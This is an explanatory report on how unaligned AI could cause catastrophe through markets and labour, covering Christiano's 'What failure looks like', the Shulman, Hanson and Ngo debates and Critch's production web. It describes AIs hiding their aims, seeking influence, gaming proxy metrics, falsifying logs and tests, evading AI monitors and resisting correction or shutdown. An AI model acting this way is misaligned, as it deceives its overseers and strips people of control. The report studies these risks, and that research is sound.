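# Economic and labour-market routes to catastrophe from unaligned AI

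## What "unaligned AI" means and what an economic channel would be

Unaligned AI, or misaligned AI, is AI that pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Most writing on the subject concerns one route to disaster, in which such a system becomes more capable than people, escapes their control and takes power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this idea from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded to machines dominating humanity in 1863, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

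There is less research on whether AI could also do lasting harm through the economy. An economic channel is a causal path from AI to serious harm that runs through markets, work, firms or finance. Only some proposed channels involve a misaligned AI, so whether they all count as dangers of unaligned AI depends a good deal on the definition of "unaligned".

The catastrophe at issue is existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that this includes extinction, a collapse without recovery and a dystopia without escape. A recession falls well short of that because people recover from recessions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws a less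 sharp line. He told Filan (2021), an interviewer for the podcast AXRP, that he thinks about the fraction of humanity's potential that people should expect to lose, and guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. By that measure, an economic channel that destroyed part of humanity's potential would matter in proportion to the part lost.

### The phrase in *The Precipice*

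Ord lists "unaligned artificial intelligence" separately in a table of risks, and estimates about a one in ten chance that it causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. According to Fodor's (2020) critical essay on the book, Ord's total for all risks is one in six, so unaligned AI accounts for more than half of it.

Ord does not state exactly which disasters the entry covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five candidates:

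- an AI that is not even trying to do what its operators want;
- an AI that is trying, and makes a catastrophic mistake;
- an AI that serves its operator at the expense of everyone else;
- an AI that serves the values people think they hold, which differ from the values they would hold on reflection;
- an AI with no agenda at all that upsets something important, such as the nuclear balance, as a byproduct of doing its job.

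The last of these is a structural risk, meaning harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions rather than from a single accident or malicious act.

Ord's chapter, reproduced in the post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, is mostly about the first candidate. Early on, Ord mentions mass unemployment as a serious concern that could fill its own book, then turns to existential risks. He also warns that some developers will build systems to maximise profits, with little thought for ethics. Near the end he lists, among "other threats", a slow slide into a future that AI controls, as people hand over a growing share of power. The word "other" suggests that he sees this slide as separate from an AI seizing control, but it doesn't settle whether his one-in-ten figure includes the slide. The chapter therefore doesn't support quoting that figure as an estimate of economic danger.

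### Whose wishes count

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, which Christiano later called "intent alignment". The definition is deliberately narrow and covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. If an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, the AI is mistaken but still aligned. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, since neither "trying" nor "what the operator wants" has a clear meaning for a machine.

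Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, similarly defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. By this definition, an AI that tries to make money on the stock market but picks the wrong shares has failed without being misaligned. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation.

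Economists noticed that both definitions cover only the relationship between an AI and the people it works for, and leave out whether what those people want is good for anyone else. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) separate direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it increases political polarisation but carries on. The model does what Mark wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. In a variant, Mark is dismayed by what he finds, and they treat the case as a problem of direct alignment, even though the software could be identical.

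*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to society itself, calling an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, calls a system misaligned when it conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

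Intent alignment is a property of an AI system, while the alignment of a societal system is the degree to which an economy, state or culture produces what people want, regardless of the goals of the AIs inside it.

About half of the dispute over economic channels is about which definition to use. For example, one forecast is that automation will leave most people powerless even though every AI does as its owner asks. That outcome is clearly misalignment under the societal definition but not under Christiano's, so two people can accept every step of the forecast and still disagree about whether it describes unaligned AI.

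The other half concerns the world: how likely such an outcome is, whether it would be permanent, and how much danger would remain if developers solved intent alignment. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that attention should go to the problem of many people delegating to many AIs. Carlsmith disagrees, writing that he would feel substantially better about the whole situation if the single-system problem were solved. People can use a narrow definition without sharing Carlsmith's view. Christiano chose his narrow definition partly because he thinks the broader problems are less urgent and call for different techniques, but he told Filan that AI brings many risks besides misalignment.

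### Loss of control and takeover

"Loss of control" also lacks a common, clear definition in the AI literature, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which found little help in other safety-critical industries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a higher bar, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A footnote distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control fades. The chapter covers only the active kind, and a separate section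 covers labour-market effects.

Later work has moved towards the passive kind. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts the older picture, in which a system either crosses a threshold or does not, with accounts in which people gradually lose control through dependency. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) go further and ask what people would be losing control of. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people could lose control of their food supply, for example, because AI disrupts it, even if no AI gains control of anything.

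In this report, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems that matter to them. AI takeover is the form of loss of control in which one or more AIs seize decisive power against human wishes. For example, a hospital that cannot function without scheduling software its staff no longer understand has lost some control, but no AI has taken it over.

### The standard argument

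The argument that unaligned AI leads to takeover has five steps.

1. **Developers build a capable agent.** Carlsmith asks for three properties. The system outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans. And it understands what gaining power over people would do for those plans. He expects strong incentives to build such systems, chiefly because they would be useful.

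2. **Its goal differs from ours.** Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a cleverer system need not be a kinder one. Ord adds that human values are too complex to write down, and that inferring them from behaviour would yield a flawed copy. Training can also go wrong in simpler ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin which always lay in one place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

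3. **Almost any goal gives it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.** This is the thesis of instrumental convergence. A system that maximises some reward will get less of it if somebody turns it off, and less of what it currently counts as reward if somebody rewrites the goal. Money and computing power help with nearly everything. No fear or malice enters into it.

4. **Oversight fails.** People would interfere with a system that behaved this way, and a capable system could predict as much, so it has a reason to conceal its aims until interference comes too late. Sceptics reply that an AI clever enough to take over would surely understand that people do not want this. Ord agrees that it would understand. Its knowledge of the mismatch is exactly what would give it a motive to deceive.

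5. **It gains decisive power.** Ord sketches a route in which the system hides copies of itself across the internet, takes over unsecured computers, and acquires money and human helpers. It then escalates through better technology or by manipulating leaders. Carlsmith does not require a single winner. Many separate episodes of power-seeking could add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone.

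Each step can fail. Carlsmith multiplied rough probabilities for his six premises and arrived at about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he raised in 2022 to more than 10 percent. Some experts think that AI will never reach the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Carlsmith himself is unconvinced by the popular analogy that people are to AI as chimpanzees are to people, because people can shape a great deal about the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

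This argument differs from others because it involves an adversary, a power-seeking AI that would work against the people who wanted to contain it. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. Several of the economic channels involve no such adversary.

### One delivery company, four channels

The owners of a delivery company might replace its ten thousand drivers with self-driving vans and its few hundred managers with AI agents that set prices, plan routes, sign contracts and pay bills. This could cause harm through any of four channels.

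**A misaligned AI uses money, trade and contracts to gain power.** Suppose the main management system has acquired a goal of its own, say to keep running and to enlarge its computing capacity. Its job already gives it bank accounts and the authority to sign contracts, so it doesn't need to break into anything. It leases servers on ten-year terms, sets up subsidiaries and pays contractors who don't know what they are working towards. It also ties customers' operations so closely to its software that switching it off would ruin them. This is the standard argument with commerce as the means, and Ord's sketch already includes an economic stage in which the system pays people to act for it. The misaligned system is the management AI, and its money is useful because the markets around it can be working normally.

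**Many deployed AIs pursue proxy goals while running much of the economy.** A proxy goal is a measurable target, such as profit or clicks, that stands in for what people care about. For example, the owners of a delivery company want parcels to arrive and roads to stay safe, but they train their AI management agents on the on-time rate, the number of complaints and the quarterly margin. The agents learn to improve these figures by logging a parcel as delivered when the van enters the street and by making the complaint form hard to find. A regulator could correct one such company, but correction gets much harder once the regulator, the insurers and the press depend on AI systems with the same fault, because nobody then has reliable information about what is happening.

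Christiano, who published an account of this kind of failure in 2019, described it to Filan as a world with ten bad employees for every human being. He said people might be unable to take the work back because nothing else would do it as efficiently and because the systems could by then stop them. In this case each AI is misaligned, perhaps only slightly, which makes the economy misaligned. If the owners care only about profit, however, the agents are doing what their operators want, and the failure is one of social alignment. It may also be hard to trace the fault to any one system. Carlsmith imagines a chief executive's job split between one system that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings, a third that predicts legal and ethical objections and a fourth that assigns tasks. The combination tries to maximise the company's earnings, although none of the four systems does so individually.

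**AIs obey their owners, but people lose bargaining power because nobody needs their work.** In this case, the company's AI is honest with its shareholders, follow their instructions and stops when they tell it to. The drivers could once strike or leave for a competitor, and the government wanted the tax on their wages. Once no firm needs drivers, and later warehouse staff or accountants, a strike threatens nobody. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economy, state and culture, on firms and governments ceasing to depend on people in this way. Although no AI in this case is misaligned, the economy is, and the state may become so too. The shareholders have as much control as before, for now, which fits Chin and colleagues' point that control is always relative to some person or group.

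**Economic disruption weakens institutions and makes other catastrophes more likely.** Suppose the company and its competitors dismiss all their drivers within a year. Towns lose tax income, banks write off mortgages, and voters turn on a government that has run out of money to help them. Then a pandemic, a war scare or an attempted AI takeover occurs, and the state cannot contain it, though it might have done so a few years earlier. The job losses are a risk factor, meaning that they make a catastrophe more likely but are not one themselves. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is similar, in that smaller AI harms build up until a trigger causes collapse. Institutions can weaken in this way without misaligned AI, though a misaligned AI might trigger the eventual catastrophe. The institutions may still have the right aims but lack the means to achieve them.

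A real company could be on more than one of these paths at once. Carlsmith notes that an automated economy might suit a power-seeking AI better than one that depends on human labour. Automated vans and warehouses that work as instructed would then make it easier for a disobedient system to do without people.

### Four questions for every channel

1. **Does it need a misaligned AI?** If every AI in the story can be doing what its operator wants, the channel is not a risk of unaligned AI in the narrow sense, however grave it may be.

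2. **Would intent alignment remove it?** This asks about the remedy, and the answer does not follow from the cause. The drivers lose their bargaining power with no misaligned AI anywhere. Even so, trustworthy AI advisers might help them see what was coming and organise against it, provided that they could afford such advisers and still had some leverage to use.

3. **Does it end in the same place as takeover?** Takeover is permanent, and it affects nearly everyone. A channel that leads to twenty years of hardship followed by recovery is a different kind of event. So is one that leaves most people comfortable and without influence, and there the answer depends on whether they could ever regain it.

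4. **Can it happen without AIs seeking power?** Tests for deception or resistance to shutdown look for an AI working against its overseers. The delivery company's obedient management system would pass every one of them on the day the last driver left.

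## Slow failure through AI that pursues the wrong targets

One chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes what could happen if no single AI took over the world. Bostrom assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, that governments regulate them lightly and that the law protects property well. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he expects wages to fall to about the price of the substitutes, possibly below what a person needs to live on. All income would then go to capital. People who owned some of it would become very wealthy, and everyone else might depend on charity or redistribution.

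Bostrom also worries that if every new person or digital mind received a share of a common pool, the population would grow until the shares became tiny, and software can multiply much faster than people can. Requiring parents to provide for their own offspring would avoid this. In the bleakest version, most humans are "idle rentiers" who live on small savings or state subsidies and can't afford the anti-ageing medicine and other technology around them. *Superintelligence 18*, the guide to the next part of the chapter, treats this as possible but not especially likely, because people with some investments should do well unless they lose their property or have too many descendants. Bostrom also suggests that minds competing for wages might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them earn, which would leave an advanced civilisation with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

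The economist Robin Hanson described such a world in *The Age of Em* (2016). Its workers are emulations, software copies of human brains, which are so cheap to duplicate that their wages fall close to subsistence.

The harm in Bostrom's chapter comes from prices and from who owns what, so it doesn't require misaligned AI. In Paul Christiano's account, published five years later, AIs also work throughout the economy, but they pursue the wrong targets.

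### Getting what people measure

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) as an alternative to the usual picture of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. Its two parts describe what he considers the most important problems if developers fail to solve intent alignment.

Part I starts by distinguishing tasks that can be done well by trial and error from tasks that require an understanding of why an action would have good results. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever ones work. Trial and error is nearly useless for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because it may take years to find out whether she helped to create the society he wants. Christiano's other examples include raising people's reported satisfaction versus helping them live well, and increasing someone's wealth on paper versus increasing their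 real control over resources.

Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning would strengthen this bias, since it can search enormous numbers of strategies for the ones that improve a given measure. Companies would raise profits at first by serving customers, and eventually by manipulating them, capturing regulators, and committing extortion and theft. Shareholders who tried to do good with the profits would have advisers skilled at persuading them that they had succeeded, even if they had not.

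Law enforcement is another of Christiano's examples. Suppose a city trains AI systems to reduce the number of reported crimes. At first, the systems send patrols to the streets with the most burglaries, and both crime and reports of crime fall. Reducing crime further is hard, and through trial and error the systems find easier ways to lower the count, such as using a reporting form that takes an hour to fill in or filing burglaries as lost property. After a journalist notices, the council bans the long form and starts surveying residents about how safe they feel, and fixes like these work for a while.

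Some years later, the systems are so complicated that nobody on the council's staff can tell which improvements are real. The staff give the job of designing better measures to another AI, and judge it by something they can count, such as how many residents complain about police statistics. That AI also pursues its measured target instead of what the staff want. The easiest way to keep all the numbers low may now be to hide police failures and put pressure on people who complain. A candidate for mayor who promised honest figures would make it harder for many systems to meet their targets, including the ones that advise on campaigns and draft legislation. Each would work against her to protect its own target, without coordinating with the others. Christiano expects large attempts at reform to fail in roughly this way, because millions of systems with simple goals will oppose them.

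In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense it, and populist movements would push for reform without knowing what to change. A country that did slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree about whether life was getting worse, partly because most people really would be getting richer for a while, and partly because the AI systems would be good at making things look prosperous.

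Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, have since built an economic model of a similar gap. In their model, more computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but checking the result stays expensive because it takes human time and experience. Work that is cheap to automate is safe if checking it is affordable, but otherwise falls into what they call the "runaway risk zone", where a firm gains by using unverified AI output and everybody else bears the risk. They point out that the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose output a person can check in seconds.

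In their model, checking could also get harder over time for two reasons. Firms that automate junior jobs stop producing the experienced staff who could later supervise AI, and senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. Using one AI to check another gives false confidence if both have the same blind spots. The eventual danger is a "hollow economy", with very high measured output and declining human control.

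The model makes Part I more precise, but it doesn't show that the outcome is likely. It depends heavily on the assumption that human checking can't keep up, though Catalini and colleagues think better tools, training and liability rules could expand people's capacity to check. One commenter on Christiano's post expects Part I to be solved by default because people will use capable AI to improve their own reasoning. In the police example, the council would have an AI that could explain which burglaries had vanished from the figures and why. But the council would need to be able to trust that AI, which brings back the problem of intent alignment.

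### Systems that seek influence

In Part II, some of the systems want more influence, either for its own sake or to serve another goal. Training tries out a huge number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence will score well if it understands its situation, because people will trust it with more if it does the job well. Developers therefore can't use the score to distinguish it from a system that simply wants to do the job.

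Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. The reason to worry is that influence is useful for many different goals, and few of those goals match what the developers intended. But training proceeds by small changes, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. This doesn't fully reassure him, because if the system's idea of the goal is still imperfect once it is that clever, making it seek influence slightly more could raise its score as much as slightly improving its idea of the goal. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

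Removing these systems would be difficult. If people give more responsibility to AIs that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way for an AI to gain influence. Monitoring works only while the monitor understands more than the system it watches. Once AIs outthink people, the monitors have to be AIs too, and they could have the same fault.

For a long time, the systems would mostly provide useful services, earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Now and then one would fail badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a police system might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down. These incidents could serve as warnings, but if people were good at catching small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one.

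Catastrophe comes once society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to behave strangely. Their behaviour creates more unusual conditions for other systems, which also start to fail, while frightened people make mistakes. Systems that had behaved well because it was to their advantage now have more to gain by securing their position in whatever comes afterwards. People could rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they would face powerful systems that they probably couldn't get rid of. Christiano also describes a quieter ending in which a general gives an order and the automated army ignores it.

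The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned why the failures would coincide. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police one another. He compared them to world leaders, saying that the world might not recover if they all launched coups at the same time, but that this was unlikely unless they had strong ways to coordinate and make binding commitments to one another. Wei Dai, who often writes on AI risk, replied that China's military commanders did something similar in the warlord era without close coordination, and that AIs might act if they expected people to take their influence back. Ngo still thought that coordinating a catastrophe against the opposition of the rest would be hard if each system had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

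### How long the slow phase lasts

In a well-known exchange in the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that the wording misleads readers into thinking no robot armies are involved. He pointed to an article in the news outlet Vox, whose writer took the first scenario to be one of human irrelevance and "influence" to mean the power to persuade. Shulman thought that AIs with bad proxy goals or a drive for influence would end up controlling military force and use it to take what people own.

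Christiano agreed that Vox had misunderstood him and said that he counts control of the military as a central example of influence. He was reluctant to emphasize robot armies because failure should come well before AIs could defeat a united humanity, and talk of armies might make unity look like a solution. Shulman answered that AIs end up controlling the means of force either way, and that readers should know this. Christiano conceded that he had miscommunicated the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

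They also disagreed about Part I. Christiano expected that developers could build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable on video. Shulman reminded him that Christiano's own writing had discussed AIs that tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that he was describing the most likely kind of failure, and that he expects people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they don't, he thinks they will probably still prevent the crudest failures for a while.

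Christiano had already made a larger concession in the same comment as his remark about videos. He expects AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before technology accelerates extremely rapidly, so the period in which people lose control of society could look brief to an onlooker. "In that sense Part I is misleading," he wrote. He had focused on the slow phase because it contains the last moments when anyone could still do something. Later in the exchange, he estimated that a robot takeover would follow perhaps on the order of a year after things started going badly wrong, depending on how early alignment failed.

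Shulman doubted that the slow phase would be stable. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as feeds that maximise clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, he thought they would soon lose nearly everything else. He could imagine a mixed world in which, for example, AIs had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AIs remained under human control.

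Going by Christiano's own comments, Part I is closer to the opening stage of an AI takeover than to a long economic decay. People sometimes cite it as the latter, and Christiano encouraged that reading by introducing it as a "slow-rolling catastrophe". The economic phase matters mainly because it puts AIs in charge of companies, police forces and armies, and weakens people's ability to notice and respond.

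### What the account leaves out

Wei Dai objected that no single story could capture most of the risk, and listed five others:

1. AI-powered persuasion makes everyone effectively insane.
2. Groups of people settle different parts of the universe with the help of their AIs, and some of the societies they build are terrible or waste most of what they could have had.
3. AIs can merge their goals and so avoid the coordination costs that limit the size of human organisations. Some governments let one AI run their whole economy to stay competitive, and it eventually turns on everyone.
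4. The same pressure to merge leads AIs to fix their values too early, including mistaken versions of human values.
5. A single system gains a decisive advantage quickly, as in the traditional story.

Christiano regarded the third and fifth as risk factors that would make his own scenario worse. He said the other three are different problems because they don't come from a failure of intent alignment, though aligned AI might help with them. Wei Dai found this classification odd. Mass manipulation seemed to him an extreme case of getting what you measure, while the economy run by one AI seemed a separate problem. He also worried that a vivid story would make readers forget the other dangers.

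The third scenario is the most economic of the five. If merged companies are much more efficient than separate ones, competition could remove a safeguard that many critics of Christiano expect, in which a large number of AIs with different employers keep one another in check.

### Hanson's objection from economics

Hanson thought Christiano had ignored a large body of research. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he treats an AI as an agent, someone paid to act for another person, who is called the principal. The principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent may get away with doing less or charging more. The extra it earns this way is called an agency rent. The principal may also get less of what she wants, which is called agency failure.

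Hanson expects both to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI lets people achieve twice as much, they might lose twice as much to agency problems but would still come out well ahead. Christiano's story seems to him to require losses so large that people end up worse off than with no AI at all, and he knows of no research supporting that. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when information is hidden, when results are noisy or when agents can easily coordinate. They haven't found that smarter agents make these problems worse. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and even those agents earn modest rents. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do better with stupid ones.

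The main reply, which Christiano has made himself, is that his scenario doesn't need unusually high rents, only ordinary ones that AIs can save. Suppose a woman has an AI manage a fortune of $100 million that earns 10 percent a year. The AI keeps two percentage points as its rent and reinvests them at the same rate. She spends six and reinvests two. In the twenty-second year, the AI becomes richer than she is, although her own fortune has grown every year and is up by more than half. If what matters is people's share of influence over the future, she has still lost something important.

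The example depends on the AI being able to own things and save. Hanson expects most of the money that AIs earn to go to their owners, just as most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to slaveholders. A system that its operator switches off after every task would struggle to accumulate anything. But an AI doesn't need a bank account to gain influence. Extra computing power, or officials who depend on its advice, might serve it just as well.

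Principal-agent research is also weak evidence for either side. Most of its models assume that courts will enforce contracts, which may not hold if AIs become stronger than the police and the army. They also tend to assume that the principal reasons at least as well as the agent. A search that included interviews with contract theorists turned up only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Hanson maintains that such models exist and don't show huge rents. The models also usually don't allow for a principal who is unaware that some harmful action is possible. For example, an employer who rewards an AI for removing carbon dioxide, without knowing of a chemical reaction that would also use up the oxygen, has accidentally given it an incentive to cause a disaster. Such cases are easy to model, so economists have had little reason to study them, and their absence from the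 literature doesn't show that they can't happen.

Some features of AI would increase rents and others would reduce them. Agents tend to collect higher rents on complex, opaque tasks, and AIs may get more of those tasks. But an AI is easy to copy, and a principal who can choose among many equally good agents can pick the one that causes her the least trouble.

Christiano answered the example of the child monarch by adding a neighbouring kingdom. When the king next door gets cleverer advisers, the child has to rely more on her own to keep up, and gives more and more power to people whose reasoning she can't follow. Others pointed out that advisers have overthrown child rulers, a risk that models of pay and effort usually omit. These overthrows would count against Hanson's argument only if child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult rulers did.

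Hanson's objection succeeds against one reading of Part I, in which bad service from AI agents is enough to impoverish everyone, but Christiano doesn't hold that view. In his reply, the harm comes later, when AIs use what they have accumulated to outvote, outbid or fight people. Hanson isn't very troubled by the prospect of people being outbid. He thinks people could live comfortably as a kind of retired class if the AIs obeyed the law and respected property. Christiano thinks that losing most influence over the future would be a great loss even if people remained comfortable, so part of their disagreement is about what to value.

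In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson repeated his separate argument that even if AI agents turn out to be unusually troublesome, it's too early to put much effort into the problem, because people will know far more about these systems later. This depends on having enough time later, and Christiano's guess that the slow phase will last about a year leaves very little.

### Whether bad targets are enough

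Another criticism is that AIs will pursue bad measures, but that this threatens humanity's survival or long-term future only if they also seek power. Companies have pursued profit for centuries and done plenty of damage, but governments passed laws on pollution and things improved. A bad target causes permanent harm only if something stops people from correcting it.

Defenders of Part I have suggested that AI may be hard to correct because it may change too fast for regulators, it may be too hard to understand, and the economy may come to depend on it as it depends on fossil fuels. Critics accept that the economy may come to depend on AI, but argue that it could still replace a bad AI with a better one. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, began by maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from what viewers said they liked. Critics therefore see "getting what you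 measure" as one route into the standard argument about power-seeking AI, not as a separate existential risk.

Christiano largely seems to agree. In the exchange with Shulman, he wrote that the kind of fault described in Part II is the only reason to worry about AI killing everyone. But he also says there is no clean line between a system whose measure has broken down and one that has stopped pursuing the measure at all, so the two parts are harder to separate than that remark suggests.

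His later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, shows how one could turn into the other. He describes an economy in which AIs run warehouses and data centres, write most code, do most trading and monitor one another. Because people no longer understand the work, they train the AIs on results. An AI that pursues a high score might first flatter the people who judge it, then write code that fools their tests, falsify the logs, or tamper with a server so that nobody can discover what happened. In the extreme case, AIs could collectively disempower humanity to ensure that nobody ever lowers their scores.

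Christiano doesn't expect an AI to move steadily along this path, because people would catch it at the intermediate stages. When they penalize it in training, it could learn to stop cheating or to cheat only when it won't get caught. He doesn't know which it would learn. He says that if the problem is real, experiments will probably show it clearly in advance.

On this account, a system can resist correction simply because correction would worsen its score. The police system in the earlier example suppresses complaints because an honest investigation would increase the number of reported crimes. Ruling the city is not its goal, but the council may find it just as hard to correct as a system with that goal. A critic could reasonably answer that this is still power-seeking. Either way, the failure in Part I becomes permanent when a system protects its score against the people who set its target.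 If people can still change the target, Part I describes bad government and wasted opportunities, from which a society can recover.

### Below 0.1 percent or near 90 percent

The widest disagreement was over how likely Christiano's two scenarios are to lead to an existential catastrophe. A critic put the chance at less than 0.1 percent, and a commenter replied that it should be something like 90 percent and that the catastrophe would be extinction.

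The low estimate assumes that each AI is far from being able to take over alone, that each runs only a small part of the world (probably less than 1 percent), that their goals differ, so they mostly don't cooperate, and that companies introduce them years apart, which leaves time to learn from mistakes. If an AI chief executive ran a factory that used up too much oxygen, an AI journalist would report it and an AI policymaker would write a rule against it. The critic also sets a high bar for catastrophe. Isolated peoples in the Amazon don't depend on modern technology and would survive its failure, and Europe recovered from the fall of Rome in about a thousand years. The critic therefore recommends ordinary regulation of how people use AI and sees little role for alignment research in this scenario.

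The high estimate assumes more capable AIs. People have driven many species to extinction, and chimpanzees close to it, without planning to, because they wanted land and timber and the animals were in the way. Many powerful AIs that pursued their own goals and cared nothing for people could end human life in the same way, even if they never cooperated. Another commenter expected public outcry and lawsuits to work against the factory early on, while people still controlled the media and the government. Later, AIs would settle the question of oxygen among themselves, and human opinion would matter only if some of them cared about it.

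The two figures may measure different things. The 90 percent appears to be the chance of extinction if the scenario happens, whereas the 0.1 percent could include the chance that it never happens. Someone who thought the scenario had a one in a thousand chance of happening, but would almost certainly be fatal if it did, could accept both numbers. The critic also treats a deliberate takeover by a team of AIs as a separate and more likely danger, while many readers of Part II would say that Christiano is describing such a takeover. A society that survives but remains poor and powerless forever would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but would not be counted in an estimate of extinction.

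After reading the replies, the critic accepted that Christiano might have meant AIs that are already superhuman and hold positions such as head of state, and that such AIs could cause extinction if they all acted together. The critic still thought this unlikely but was less confident of any upper limit.

The remaining dispute is whether the AI journalist does its job. The low estimate depends on the systems that investigate, regulate and prosecute continuing to serve people's interests when the systems that run companies do not. This is plausible if different developers build them in different ways and their faults are unrelated. It is much less plausible if they come from the same few companies and learned from similar data by similar methods. The journalist would then have been trained to produce stories that readers rate highly, and the policymaker to produce rules that look effective,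 which are the faults that Part I describes.

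## Harm from competition that no single AI intends

In Christiano's scenarios, the AIs have the wrong aims. Other writers have asked whether competition between companies or countries could do lasting harm even if every AI did roughly what its owner wanted.

In 2019, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, structural risk. They thought the first two categories drew attention to the last step before the harm, and to a single person or system that could have prevented it by behaving better. In many situations, changing one participant's behaviour would barely change the risk.

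One example is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. A better vision system would not have saved the victim, and other engineers in the same jobs would have felt the same pressure.

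Zwetsloot and Dafoe also looked at how AI could change the pressures on people. They mention labour displacement and monopoly as examples, because AI could make replacing workers more attractive or give large firms a greater advantage, but they don't claim that either would be catastrophic. Their most developed example is military. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might strike early in a crisis for fear of losing them.

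It is unclear which risks count as structural. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah took "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber crash hardly fits that description. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the category could instead cover risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that its boundaries would then be vague. On this broader reading, a structural risk can still involve a misaligned AI.

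### The production web

Andrew Critch illustrated the idea with a story about human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The first version goes as follows.

1. **Managers automate their own jobs.** Technology companies sell assistants that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that don't use it fall behind.

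2. **Automated firms trade mostly with one another.** They negotiate faster than firms run by people. A small economy forms among companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything.

3. **Production no longer needs people.** These companies, which Critch calls the production web, can now run without anything from outside. Most of their workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone enjoys cheap goods. The companies stop using banks because human bankers are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Lawyers struggle to prove harm to consumers when prices are so low.

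4. **The companies use up what people need.** People eventually agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, but by then they depend on the factories and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies.

Critch then changed the details, but every version ends in extinction. In one, engineers automate their work before managers do. In another, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries give way. A much faster version begins with trading software that anyone can download.

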